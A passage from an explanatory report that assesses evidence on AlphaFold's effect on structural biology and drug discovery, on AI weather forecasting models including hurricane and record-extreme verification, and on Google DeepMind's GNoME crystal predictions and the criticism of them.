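Finally, a real gain among adopters might be hard to see in the field's total output. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that papers citing AlphaFold 2 accounted for 20.5% of the structures that experimenters deposited in 2024. If these teams produced 45% more than they would have without it, the whole field's output would be about 7% higher. An increase of that size over three years would be difficult to distinguish from ordinary growth, and Hill and Stein did see a slight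 rise. So AlphaFold may well have increased experimental output a little, but the 45 to 49% figure does not measure its effect on the whole field.

### Which proteins do experimenters now study?

AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had chosen to solve. If its predictions now affect which structures experimenters choose, those predictions also affect the data available for training later systems. Economists disagree about the direction of this effect.

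Sun and colleagues found that AlphaFold leads researchers towards unfamiliar proteins. They classed a structure as novel if, up to a year before, nobody had deposited one for a protein with a similar sequence, using a 70% threshold. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After AlphaFold 2 came out, the decline stopped, though the share did not rise. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The decline might have levelled off anyway, but a general levelling-off would not explain why the change appeared mostly among proteins that AlphaFold predicts with confidence.

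Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a study of some 530,000 proteins. They measured how much of each protein AlphaFold predicts with high confidence, and found that experimenters turned to the well-predicted proteins after the release, but mainly to those that already had a structure. For a protein predicted entirely with high confidence, total deposits of structures rose by 41% and follow-up deposits by 64%, while the number of first structures did not increase. The first structures that were solved tended to be closer to known ones. Experimenters produced more structures of proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules, and fewer from new protein families.

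These 41% and 64% increases are relative to proteins that AlphaFold covers badly, so they are compatible with a flat total. They are harder to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' result, since both studies looked at well-predicted proteins and disagreed about whether novel work declined. This may be partly because they counted differently. Sun and colleagues treat everything one team deposits on one day as a single project, so twenty versions of a familiar protein deposited together count no more than one new protein. Mohnen and Gans count each deposit, so every follow-up structure adds to their total. They also measure distance from known structures along a tree of related sequences, and a protein that is new by the 70% rule can still be fairly close to a solved relative.

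Other studies add to the disagreement. Hill and Stein saw almost no change in the average confidence score of the proteins experimenters chose. They also cite a 2026 study by Qian, which found that within narrow classes of protein, experimenters moved away from the very well-predicted ones, especially those with little use in later research. It would help to apply all these definitions to the same set of structures. For now, there isn't good reason to believe that AlphaFold is either broadening or narrowing experimental work.

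The evidence is more consistent for biologists who use protein structures but don't solve them. Sun and colleagues studied papers that draw on structural information. They found that by 2025, the share of these papers dealing with genes whose proteins had no experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. Hill and Stein used a different method and different data, but also concluded that AlphaFold directed attention to neglected proteins.

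### From a structure to a drug

Most drugs are small molecules that work by binding to a protein and changing what it does. Hill and Stein use saquinavir to illustrate the path from a protein to a drug. Saquinavir was the first of a class of HIV drugs that block the virus's protease, an enzyme the virus needs to replicate.

Researchers first showed that HIV's protease was worth attacking by disabling it with mutations and finding that the virus was no longer infectious. Structural biologists then solved its structure in 1989. Chemists used the shape of the binding site to design molecules that would fit into it, then tested and improved them. Researchers next studied, largely in animals, how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug and whether it is toxic. Trials in people followed, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved saquinavir in 1995. The six years from structure to approval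 were exceptionally fast because regulators were hurrying to respond to AIDS, and the process usually takes 10 to 15 years.

AlphaFold can help most at the chemists' stage, where a structure lets them screen molecules on a computer before making any. Hill and Stein looked for an effect at this stage using ChEMBL, a public database of experiments that test whether molecules bind to proteins. They again compared proteins with and without an earlier structure, and found no detectable increase in tests on those with newly predicted structures in the three years after the release.

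This is only weak evidence that there was no effect. The estimate is very uncertain because only 1% of Swiss-Prot proteins have any entries in ChEMBL, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret. If the result is right, Hill and Stein think the reason is more likely to be that researchers don't yet know enough about what the newly predicted proteins do than that experimenters had already solved all the useful targets. A US government research programme estimates that drugs could act on up to 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of those. Few chemists will design a drug for a protein before someone has shown that it matters in a disease, and a structure alone can't show that. The rise in basic research may eventually supply this knowledge, and papers on how unsolved proteins relate to disease had increased markedly by 2024.

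Getting structures faster would also shorten the process only modestly. If a structure took one year of a twelve-year project, having it immediately would shorten the project by about 8%, or not at all if biologists were still studying the disease during that year. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Hill argues that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that fully automating any one task would not meaningfully speed it up.

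That may be too strong, because a tool could help by preventing failures as well as by saving time. Most candidates that enter trials fail. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these approximate figures, based on the FDA's:

| Trial phase | Participants | Main question | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | 33% |
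| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 25–30% |

Multiplied together, these rates mean that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. A tool that doubled the success rate in Phase 2 would double the number of drugs that succeed, which is far more valuable than saving a year at the start. But a drug can fit its protein perfectly and still fail in Phase 2 if blocking the protein doesn't help patients. Preventing such failures requires a better understanding of disease, and AlphaFold contributes to that only indirectly.

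### AI-designed drugs at the end of 2026

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. One earlier candidate ended in Phase 1 and another failed in Phase 2. Zasocitinib is the closest to approval, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. The term "AI-discovered" has no agreed standard, and people dispute whether zasocitinib qualifies. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used physics-based simulation together with machine learning. Its approval would therefore be weak evidence of what AI can do in medicine, and even weaker evidence about AlphaFold.

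Isomorphic Labs is a more direct test. Hassabis founded it in 2021 as an offshoot of DeepMind to turn the AlphaFold work into medicines. It designs drugs with the pharmaceutical companies Eli Lilly and Novartis, and has its own candidates for cancer and immune diseases, which it intends to take through early trials and then license to others (Fortune, 2025). Its main system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), predicts where a molecule will bind to a protein and how tightly. The company claims that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how proteins and small molecules fit together. Nobody outside the company has replicated its results, according to *Isomorphic Labs*, a profile in the trade publication The Pharma Letter.

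Isomorphic Labs has taken longer to reach its first trials than Hassabis expected. In 2025 he said the company would have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). The Pharma Letter reported that several candidates were in the safety studies regulators require before a trial, and that the company had not yet given any to a person. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $5 billion funding round on 17 November, it claimed positive results from preclinical work, but Hassabis still described the first programmes as heading towards trials. The company has now raised $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Investors evidently expect a large medical benefit,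 but the company has no results in patients yet to support that expectation.

Drug development takes 10 to 15 years, so a one-year delay is not unusual, and Isomorphic Labs, founded in 2021, would have had to move very quickly to have an approved drug by now. If one of its drugs succeeds, that may be due partly to AlphaFold's successors and partly to a different kind of system. In the same announcement, the company attributes its progress to its prediction models "combined with powerful proprietary agents" that reason about biological systems.

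## How do AI weather models work, and what have they improved?

AI models now often forecast the weather more accurately than the physics-based models that agencies have refined over many years. They provide a second test of the claim that AI can be beneficial without general agency, and weather forecasting has little in common with protein chemistry. Anyone can check a forecast within days, whereas AlphaFold's value to medicine may not be clear for another decade. However, the benefit of more accurate forecasts is much harder to measure than their accuracy.

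### Physical forecasts and the record of past weather

Agencies make a conventional forecast in three steps. First, they measure the atmosphere with satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations. These measurements leave large gaps, so the agencies then combine them with a short forecast from the previous run to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. This step is called data assimilation, and the resulting estimate is called the analysis. Finally, a supercomputer starts from the analysis and solves the physical equations for how air moves, heats up and carries moisture, advancing in small time steps until it reaches the day being forecast.

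The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the physical models that AI developers most often try to beat. HRES, its high-resolution model, takes about an hour to produce a ten-day global forecast. Faster computers make such models more accurate, but a larger archive of past weather helps only when scientists study it to find the model's errors and then improve the equations by hand.

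A learned model can use the archive directly if the records are complete and consistent. ECMWF produces such records through reanalysis, which means running one fixed version of its assimilation system over decades of old observations. The result, ERA5, describes the atmosphere on a grid with points 0.25° apart, or about 28 km at the equator. Where measurements are missing, the assimilation system's physical model fills the gaps. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns partly from physical equations, even if its designers never give it any.

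### GraphCast, step by step

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2022) introduced one of the first learned models to beat HRES on most measures. The model, built at Google DeepMind, represents the weather at one moment as 227 numbers at each of about a million grid points. These numbers include temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at the surface and at 37 levels above it.

The model takes in two of these states, the present one and the one from six hours earlier. Its first layer transfers them from the grid, whose points crowd together near the poles, to a mesh of 40,962 points spread more evenly over the globe. In each of the next 16 layers, every mesh point updates its numbers using those of the points linked to it. Some links are short and others very long, so information can travel far in a few layers. The last layer transfers the result back to the grid as a predicted change,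 which the program adds to the present state:

X(t + 6 h) = X(t) + f(X(t), X(t − 6 h))

Here X is the state of the weather and f is the network. To forecast 12 hours ahead, the program feeds the predicted state back in together with the present one. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast. The model receives no new measurements during these steps, so the loop is more like AlphaFold's recycling than like an agent adjusting to results.

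DeepMind trained the network on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, adjusting its 36.7 million parameters to reduce the squared difference between its forecasts and what happened. The network predicted only one step at first, and the team gradually raised this to 12 steps, or three days, which improved its longer forecasts. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's specialised processors, but the trained network produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one.

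For the main test, Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on weather from 2018, which the network had not seen. They tested 69 combinations of variable and height at 20 lead times up to ten days, for a total of 1,380 targets. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of them. Most of the targets where it did worse were in the stratosphere, which had the least weight in training. When the top two levels were excluded, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining targets.

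However, a model can outperform another on many targets by only small margins. GraphCast's error was 7 to 14% lower than that of HRES on the standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns. The comparison also left out rain, which many people care about most, because ERA5's rainfall data have known biases.

### Averages and ensembles

GraphCast's training objective gives it a tendency to predict averages. Suppose that a storm has an equal chance of hitting a town, bringing winds of 40 metres per second, or of missing it, leaving winds of 10. If the model forecasts a wind speed of x, its expected squared error is:

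½(x − 40)² + ½(x − 10)²

The error is smallest at x = 25, where it is 225, compared with 450 for a forecast of 40 or 10. The best-scoring forecast is therefore a moderate wind that will not occur in either case. On a map, the same effect turns a sharp storm whose position is uncertain into a weak one spread over all its possible positions, and forecasts become blurrier as uncertainty grows with time.

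HRES does not blur in this way, so it may have a higher squared error even when its forecast looks more like real weather. Lam and colleagues tested this by blurring each model's forecasts by whatever amount gave the lowest error. GraphCast still had lower error on 88.0% of targets, so the blurring explains little of its lead. But an average doesn't give the probability of a severe storm, which someone deciding whether to evacuate a town needs to know.

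Weather agencies deal with uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each follow one possible course of the weather. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, has 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If 25 of them show a storm hitting a town, the forecast probability is 50%.

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a learned ensemble model. The model uses diffusion, as AlphaFold 3 does, to turn random noise into a plausible change in the weather over the next 12 hours, guided by the two latest weather states. Thirty of these steps make a 15-day forecast. Each step starts with fresh noise, so every run produces a different forecast, and many runs make an ensemble. The individual forecasts stay sharp even 15 days ahead, and only their average is blurred.

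To score an ensemble, the team used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which takes account of both its errors and its spread:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two members drawn at random, y is the observed value, and E is the average over all draws. Lower scores are better. If half the members predict 20 °C and half predict 24 °C, and the actual temperature is 23 °C, the score is 2 − 1 = 1. If every member had predicted 20 °C, the score would be 3. An ensemble scores well only if its members are spread about as widely as the uncertainty warrants.

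Price and colleagues compared 50-member ensembles from GenCast and ENS on 2019 weather. GenCast was significantly better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets, again excluding rain. GenCast takes eight minutes to produce one 15-day forecast on one processor, and an agency with enough processors can run all the members at once.

DeepMind has since developed a successor, FGN, which it offers as WeatherNext 2. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) introduced the model, which combines four separately trained networks and generates further ensemble members by applying learned random perturbations within each one.

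### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Developers who test a model on past weather can choose the year, the variables and the forecast they compare it with. Operational forecasting is a harder test, and the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes an annual comparison of its own forecasts with those of the models it uses. The NHC first used AI models in real-time operations in 2025. Its parent agency, the National Weather Service, says that season was mainly experimental, with staff testing the tools alongside outside partners before relying on them.

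*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives these average errors for the Atlantic. Track error is the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions, in nautical miles (1.85 km each), and wind error is in knots.

| Hours ahead | 24 | 48 | 72 | 96 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track: NHC's official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
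| Track: Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Track: ECMWF's physical model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| Track: US global physical model (GFS) | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| Wind: NHC's official forecast | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| Wind: Google DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Wind: US regional hurricane model (HFAI) | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
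| Wind: ECMWF's physical model | 14.8 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 35.3 |

DeepMind's track forecasts were clearly the best up to three days ahead. At 48 hours, their error was 16% lower than the official forecast's and 48% lower than the GFS's. By five days, the lead had disappeared. On wind speed, DeepMind roughly matched the NHC's forecasters and easily beat the global physical models, but specialised hurricane models came much closer to its accuracy.

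In August 2026, DeepMind researchers claimed in *Nature* that their model gives forecasters an extra day, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The Atlantic figures support this for a comparison with ECMWF's physical model, because DeepMind's three-day error (66.5) was about the same as ECMWF's two-day error (65.2). The gain over the official NHC forecast was smaller, at about nine hours, because the NHC's error reached 66.5 at about 63 hours. The NHC's forecasters could also consult AI models during the season, so this second comparison doesn't show how AI performs against people working without it.

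These results come from one season with 13 storms, and DeepMind's model was not available for the first two. At five days, the sample is only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms. But DeepMind's model also did well in the eastern Pacific, where its track error at five days was 87 nautical miles, compared with 112 for the NHC.

In 2025, the NHC's own Atlantic track forecasts had errors 5 to 14% below the average for the previous five years. AI does not deserve all the credit, since the centre had already cut its errors at one to three days by about 75% over the past couple of decades, almost entirely without AI models.

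The NHC is using AI more in 2026. It has added DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts its staff consult, and it also uses AI models from ECMWF and the National Weather Service. In September, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported that DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors so far that year in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific, ahead of the official forecasts. The data are preliminary and came from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief.

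The 2026 Atlantic season can add little to this evidence because it had ten named storms but only one hurricane, the fewest since 1925, according to WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026). That hurricane, Isaias, hit the Florida Panhandle in October. A week before it formed, DeepMind's model indicated that a cyclone might develop, and Dan Brown, who heads the NHC's operations, told The Straits Times that the AI models predicted its track quite well. Results from the Pacific should eventually be more informative, since NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) describes an unusually busy year there.

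Brown also said that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next, and that specialists have to judge which ones to trust. In 2025 the NHC's forecasters were still better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds rise by at least 30 knots in a day.

### From better forecasts to better decisions

These scores don't measure lives or money saved. A better forecast helps only if it reaches people in time, they believe it, and they can act on it.

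Price and colleagues estimated GenCast's value to an idealised decision-maker. Preparing for a heatwave is worthwhile when its probability is greater than the cost of preparing divided by the loss from being unprepared. A forecast's relative economic value is the saving it brings compared with relying on long-term averages, divided by the saving from a perfect forecast. For extreme heat one day ahead, when preparing costs 5% of the possible loss, GenCast's value was 1.9 times that of ENS.

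This measure reflects benefit more directly than CRPS does, but it assumes that the user always acts on the probabilities and that only two outcomes matter. It estimates what a sensible user could save rather than what users actually saved.

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm in October 2025, shows how hard it is to identify AI's contribution. Four days before landfall, the NHC's track forecast was only 11 nautical miles off, according to its parent agency, NOAA. Over the storm's course, DeepMind's model was about as accurate as the official forecast or slightly better. An accurate warning probably saved lives, but to credit AI with saving them, we would need to know what the forecasters would have predicted without it and how many people would have acted differently.

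The best-known attempt to use AI forecasts in practical decisions is in India, where many farmers must decide when to sow without knowing when the monsoon will arrive. If they sow too early, a dry spell can kill the seedlings. In 2025 the agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts to 38 million farmers, up to four weeks before the rains, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. The university's researchers had blended historical data with ECMWF's AIFS, a learned model, and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines learned components with a conventional physical core. The messages went to farmers in 13 states, according to Precision Development (2025), which helped design them.

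The forecast seems to have correctly predicted an unusual pause of some weeks in the monsoon's advance. A map in Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* shows that the models predicted the dry spell 15 days ahead. Google also says that the messages helped farmers decide when to plant and whether to buy more seed. That is plausible, but the number of messages sent doesn't measure how much farmers benefited.

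Earlier programmes provide evidence that farmers respond to forecasts. In one study described in Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*, farmers planted less land after learning that the growing season would be shorter than they had expected. Another study found that accurate forecasts help farmers choose their inputs, raise yields and cut costs. These results suggest that the 2025 forecasts probably benefited farmers, but do not show by how much.

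*India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* quotes an estimate that farmers gain more than $100 for every dollar the government invests. Even if this is correct, the ratio may be high because text messages are cheap. If reaching each farmer cost five cents, an average gain of five dollars would produce that ratio. Farmers may also need more than a forecast of when the rain will start to decide what to do. Arun Shanker, an Indian agricultural scientist quoted in the same article, thinks the messages should combine rainfall with information such as soil moisture, heat stress and crop stage.

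### Record-breaking weather

Forecasts matter most before extreme events, which are rare in any training record. A network trained on 39 years of weather may do badly on an event unlike any in those years. A physical model is less vulnerable because the same equations apply in a record heatwave as on an ordinary day.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared forecasts of weather that broke the local record for that calendar month in the AI models' training data. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately. GraphCast and two Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly beat the physics-based HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES was more accurate on the records at almost every lead time.

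The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the models' predictions. Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, told Carbon Brief the result was a "warning shot" against replacing physical models too quickly.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that the comparison was unfair. All three AI models produce a single forecast that approximates an average, and an average will nearly always fall short of an extreme. HRES follows one possible course of the weather, which sometimes reaches the extreme and sometimes overshoots it. Looking only at the times when a record fell therefore favours the model that makes more extreme forecasts. Zhang and colleagues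 anticipated part of this objection by also looking at the times when the forecast, rather than the weather, exceeded the record. HRES still performed better, but the AI forecasts in that test were also averages.

Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. At three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 did 24% better than the physical ensemble at predicting whether a heat record would be broken, on a score that measures how far the forecast probabilities were from what happened. Between 39 and 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. During the July 2022 heatwave, London got hotter than any member of the physical ensemble had forecast just 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave that temperature a substantial probability.

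A statistical correction that weather services often use fixed part of the physical ensemble's failure. After Wessel and colleagues applied it, the ensemble missed only 9 to 16% of records. The AI models still had better overall scores, but by a smaller margin. The results also depended heavily on the reference data. Only 40% of the heat records in ECMWF's operational analyses were also records in ERA5, and the AI models were not consistently better when judged against ERA5. They were better when judged against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin than in the main test.

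Single AI forecasts may also contain more information about extremes than Zhang and colleagues' results suggest. If a model regularly forecasts 36 °C before days that reach 40 °C, a forecaster who knows this can correct for it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scored models after such corrections and found that GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES in most settings, even for record-breaking extremes. But Wessel and colleagues point out that such studies fit the corrections to the same data they use to score the models, so they measure potential performance rather than performance in use.

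On balance, the failure that Zhang and colleagues found is a problem for anyone who takes a single AI forecast at face value, but it does not extend to the newer ensembles, at least for heat. Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year and did not settle whether AI can predict cyclones or rainfall beyond the historical record.

AI models have a mixed record on cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 storms. On 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, FGN predicted the storm's position better than ECMWF's physical ensemble about 90% of the time. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately but made them too weak, while the physical ensemble's peak winds were closer to the reference. One likely cause is that ERA5 underestimates the winds in cyclones. DeepMind later trained FGN further on ECMWF's more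 detailed operational analyses, but its winds were still too weak.

The NHC found that DeepMind's wind forecasts were about as good as its own, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two tests measured different things. Chalumeau and colleagues took the strongest wind from the model's grid, whose squares are too coarse to capture a hurricane's narrow ring of peak winds. The NHC scored a separate estimate of each storm's maximum wind.

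In 2025, the climate scientist Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether FourCastNet, an AI model from the chip company Nvidia, could predict storms stronger than any in its training data. The version trained without storms of Category 3 or above could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. GraphCast's success with the 2024 floods in Dubai fits this pattern. The rainfall was unprecedented there, but Zhang and colleagues suggest it may have resembled past extremes in other regions.

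Storms that behave unusually can be as hard for AI models to predict as unusually strong ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physical models overall, but not rare tracks with a sudden turn, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Newer models may be better at this, since Brown says the AI models the NHC uses are good at quickly predicting shifts in complex steering patterns.

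### Where the starting conditions come from

GraphCast and GenCast need a complete description of the current weather to make a forecast. This description comes from data assimilation, which relies on a physical model, so the minute that GraphCast takes to run does not include the time needed to prepare its input. An agency that switched off its physical model would lose the starting conditions for most AI forecasts and could no longer extend the reanalysis that developers use to train new models. For now, AI has replaced the prediction step of a conventional forecast but still depends on data assimilation.

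Wessel and colleagues note that the first models to forecast directly from observations are now emerging. One of them, Aardvark Weather (*Nature*, 2025), takes in measurements from satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons and produces a forecast without a separate analysis, although its developers trained it on ERA5. ECMWF's experimental model GraphDOP learns from observations alone. If such models become accurate enough for daily use, agencies could produce forecasts without a physical model at any stage, though they would still need satellites, balloons and weather stations.

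## What has AI contributed to the discovery of new materials?

Batteries, solar panels and computer chips rely on inorganic crystals, in which atoms sit in a pattern that repeats in every direction. Since 2023, researchers have used AI to propose hundreds of thousands of new crystals. If many of these proved useful, they would extend AlphaFold's kind of success to a third field. But developers usually check a proposed crystal only with another calculation, whereas scientists can compare a predicted protein structure with an experiment and a forecast with the next week's weather.

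### Formation energy and the convex hull

The calculation estimates whether a crystal is stable. It starts from the crystal's formation energy, which is its energy minus that of the same atoms as pure elements, usually given in electronvolts (eV) per atom. A negative value means that the elements release energy when they combine. Even then, the crystal may not be stable, because its atoms might have even lower energy as a mixture of other compounds.

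Here is an invented example. Elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −0.60 eV per atom. The pure elements are at 0 by definition. A candidate with the formula A₃B has to compete with a mixture of pure A and AB. For every four atoms, two are in pure A and two are in AB, so the mixture's average energy is −0.30. The table compares three candidates with the best mixture available to them:

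| Candidate | Formation energy (eV per atom) | Best mixture of A, B and AB | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₃B | −0.35 | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| A₂B | −0.42 | −0.40 | −0.02 |
| AB₃ | −0.25 | −0.30 | +0.05 |

On a graph of energy against composition, the lowest-energy mixtures form a line called the convex hull. AB₃ is 0.05 eV above the hull, so it could lower its energy by breaking down into AB and B. The other two are below the hull, so each looks like a new stable compound.

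However, each discovery changes the hull. Once A₃B is on the list, A₂B is compared with a mixture of A₃B and AB, whose average energy is −0.433 eV. A₂B is now 0.013 eV above the new hull and no longer counts as stable, so only one of the two crystals that were below the old hull is on the new one.

Researchers usually calculate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), which uses an approximate quantum-mechanical description of a crystal's electrons, normally at absolute zero.

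### Why a stable crystal may be hard to make

Being on the hull is only a rough guide to whether chemists can make a crystal. Only about half the experimentally reported crystals in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main archive of known inorganic crystals, are on the hull, though 90% of the others are within 0.067 eV of it, according to an earlier finding cited in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026). Diamond, for example, lasts even though it is unstable, since carbon has a lower energy as graphite.

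A stable crystal can also be difficult to make. Chemists often make inorganic crystals by heating mixed powders, which may react to form something else. LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃ are almost equally far above the hull, at 0.031 and 0.033 eV. Schlesinger and colleagues scored how well the starting powders favour each compound over its competitors, where a lower score is better. LaGaO₃ scored 0.040 and LaNb₃O₉ scored 0.102, largely because its ingredients release much more energy by forming a different compound, LaNbO₄.

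Schlesinger and colleagues then examined 2,673 hypothetical oxides from Chemeleon, a generative AI model. About 60% were more than 0.1 eV above the hull, where few known crystals lie. Of the rest, about 60% had no recipe that scored as well as most successful syntheses, so only about one in six oxides passed both tests. A crystal that fails a test might still be possible to make, but the researchers found that four machine-learning models that predict whether chemists can make a crystal were generally too optimistic compared with these tests. Chemists rarely report failed attempts, so the models have few failures to learn from.

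Stability also doesn't indicate whether a crystal differs much from known ones, or whether it conducts lithium, resists scratching or has any other property an engineer might want.

### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

Google DeepMind's GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) searches for stable crystals in a loop, which Merchant and Cubuk (2023) describe in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*:

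1. Programs propose candidates. Some candidates are known crystals with different elements substituted, and others start as chemical formulas without a structure.
2. A graph neural network predicts how stable each candidate is. It represents a crystal as a set of atoms with links between them.
3. DFT calculations check the promising candidates.
4. The team adds the results to the training data, retrains the network and starts again.

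According to *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, a review of the field, some of the substitutions are partial, replacing only some of an element's atoms. Partial substitutions greatly increase the number of candidates and matter to the later dispute about novelty.

The loop raised the share of candidates that DFT confirmed as stable from under 10% to over 80%. This is a considerable technical achievement, because DFT calculations take a lot of computing time and a better network wastes fewer of them on unstable candidates. But the percentage only measures how often DFT agrees with the network, so it doesn't show whether DFT's predictions hold up in the laboratory.

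GNoME found 2.2 million crystals below the hull of earlier discoveries. Most of them were above the hull once other GNoME crystals were added, as A₂B was in the example, which left about 380,000 on the final hull. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the *Nature* paper on GNoME, reports that 48,000 stable crystals were already known, about 20,000 of them from experiments.

DeepMind equated the 2.2 million crystals with nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. Merchant and Cubuk don't explain the figure, but they credit earlier computational projects with finding 28,000 stable materials in a decade, and the arithmetic fits:

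2,200,000 crystals ÷ 2,800 a year ≈ 786 years

The earlier projects' total counts only crystals that were on the hull, while most of the 2.2 million are not. Using only the 380,000 that are gives about 136 years. Either figure compares two rates of calculation and does not show how fast chemists can make or use the predicted crystals.

### Are GNoME's crystals new, makeable and useful?

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the 384,870 stable structures that DeepMind released. They looked for compounds that were novel, credible (meaning that chemists could make them) and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three.

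Their main objection is that GNoME's predictions neglect disorder. Terbium and samarium are so chemically similar that in a real crystal they would almost certainly be mixed at random across the same kind of site. DFT calculations require a definite atom at every site, and they are done at absolute zero, so they leave out the effect of heat, which favours random arrangements. GNoME therefore lists TbSmSeO₂ as a new crystal with terbium and samarium in separate positions, but a chemist would expect a random mixture of the two metals in a structure already known from La₂SeO₂.

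Cheetham and Seshadri found a known structure corresponding to each of ten randomly chosen entries. Ten is a small sample, but the whole list shows signs of the same problem. Placing similar atoms in separate positions usually makes a crystal less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, which account for about 34% of its structures, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks one, and it accounts for 1%.

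*Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) reports a more direct test, which used DFT calculations to find how a crystal's energy changes when similar atoms swap places. For 23 GNoME entries, scrambling the atoms raised the energy by a median of 0.0001 eV per atom, compared with 0.036 eV for ten experimental crystals. In 18 of the 23, the arrangements were interchangeable below room temperature, so the order that made the crystal "new" would probably not survive in a laboratory. The researchers had picked these entries from structures that already looked suspicious, so the proportion in the full list may be much lower.

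Some entries in GNoME's list are impractical because they contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. Cheetham and Seshadri count 41,667 of these, about 11% of the list. They also object to the word "material", which chemists normally reserve for a compound with some demonstrated use. By that definition, GNoME had produced a list of proposed compounds but no new materials. But they accept that the overall compositions are credible and the underlying approach is sound. They expect the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, though they had not found any.

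DeepMind told 404 Media, for *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, that it stood by all the paper's claims. It said that scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that it had intended GNoME to put different elements into known structures. New compositions in known structures can be valuable, so the second point answers part of the criticism, but not the objection that many of the compositions are random mixtures of known compounds.

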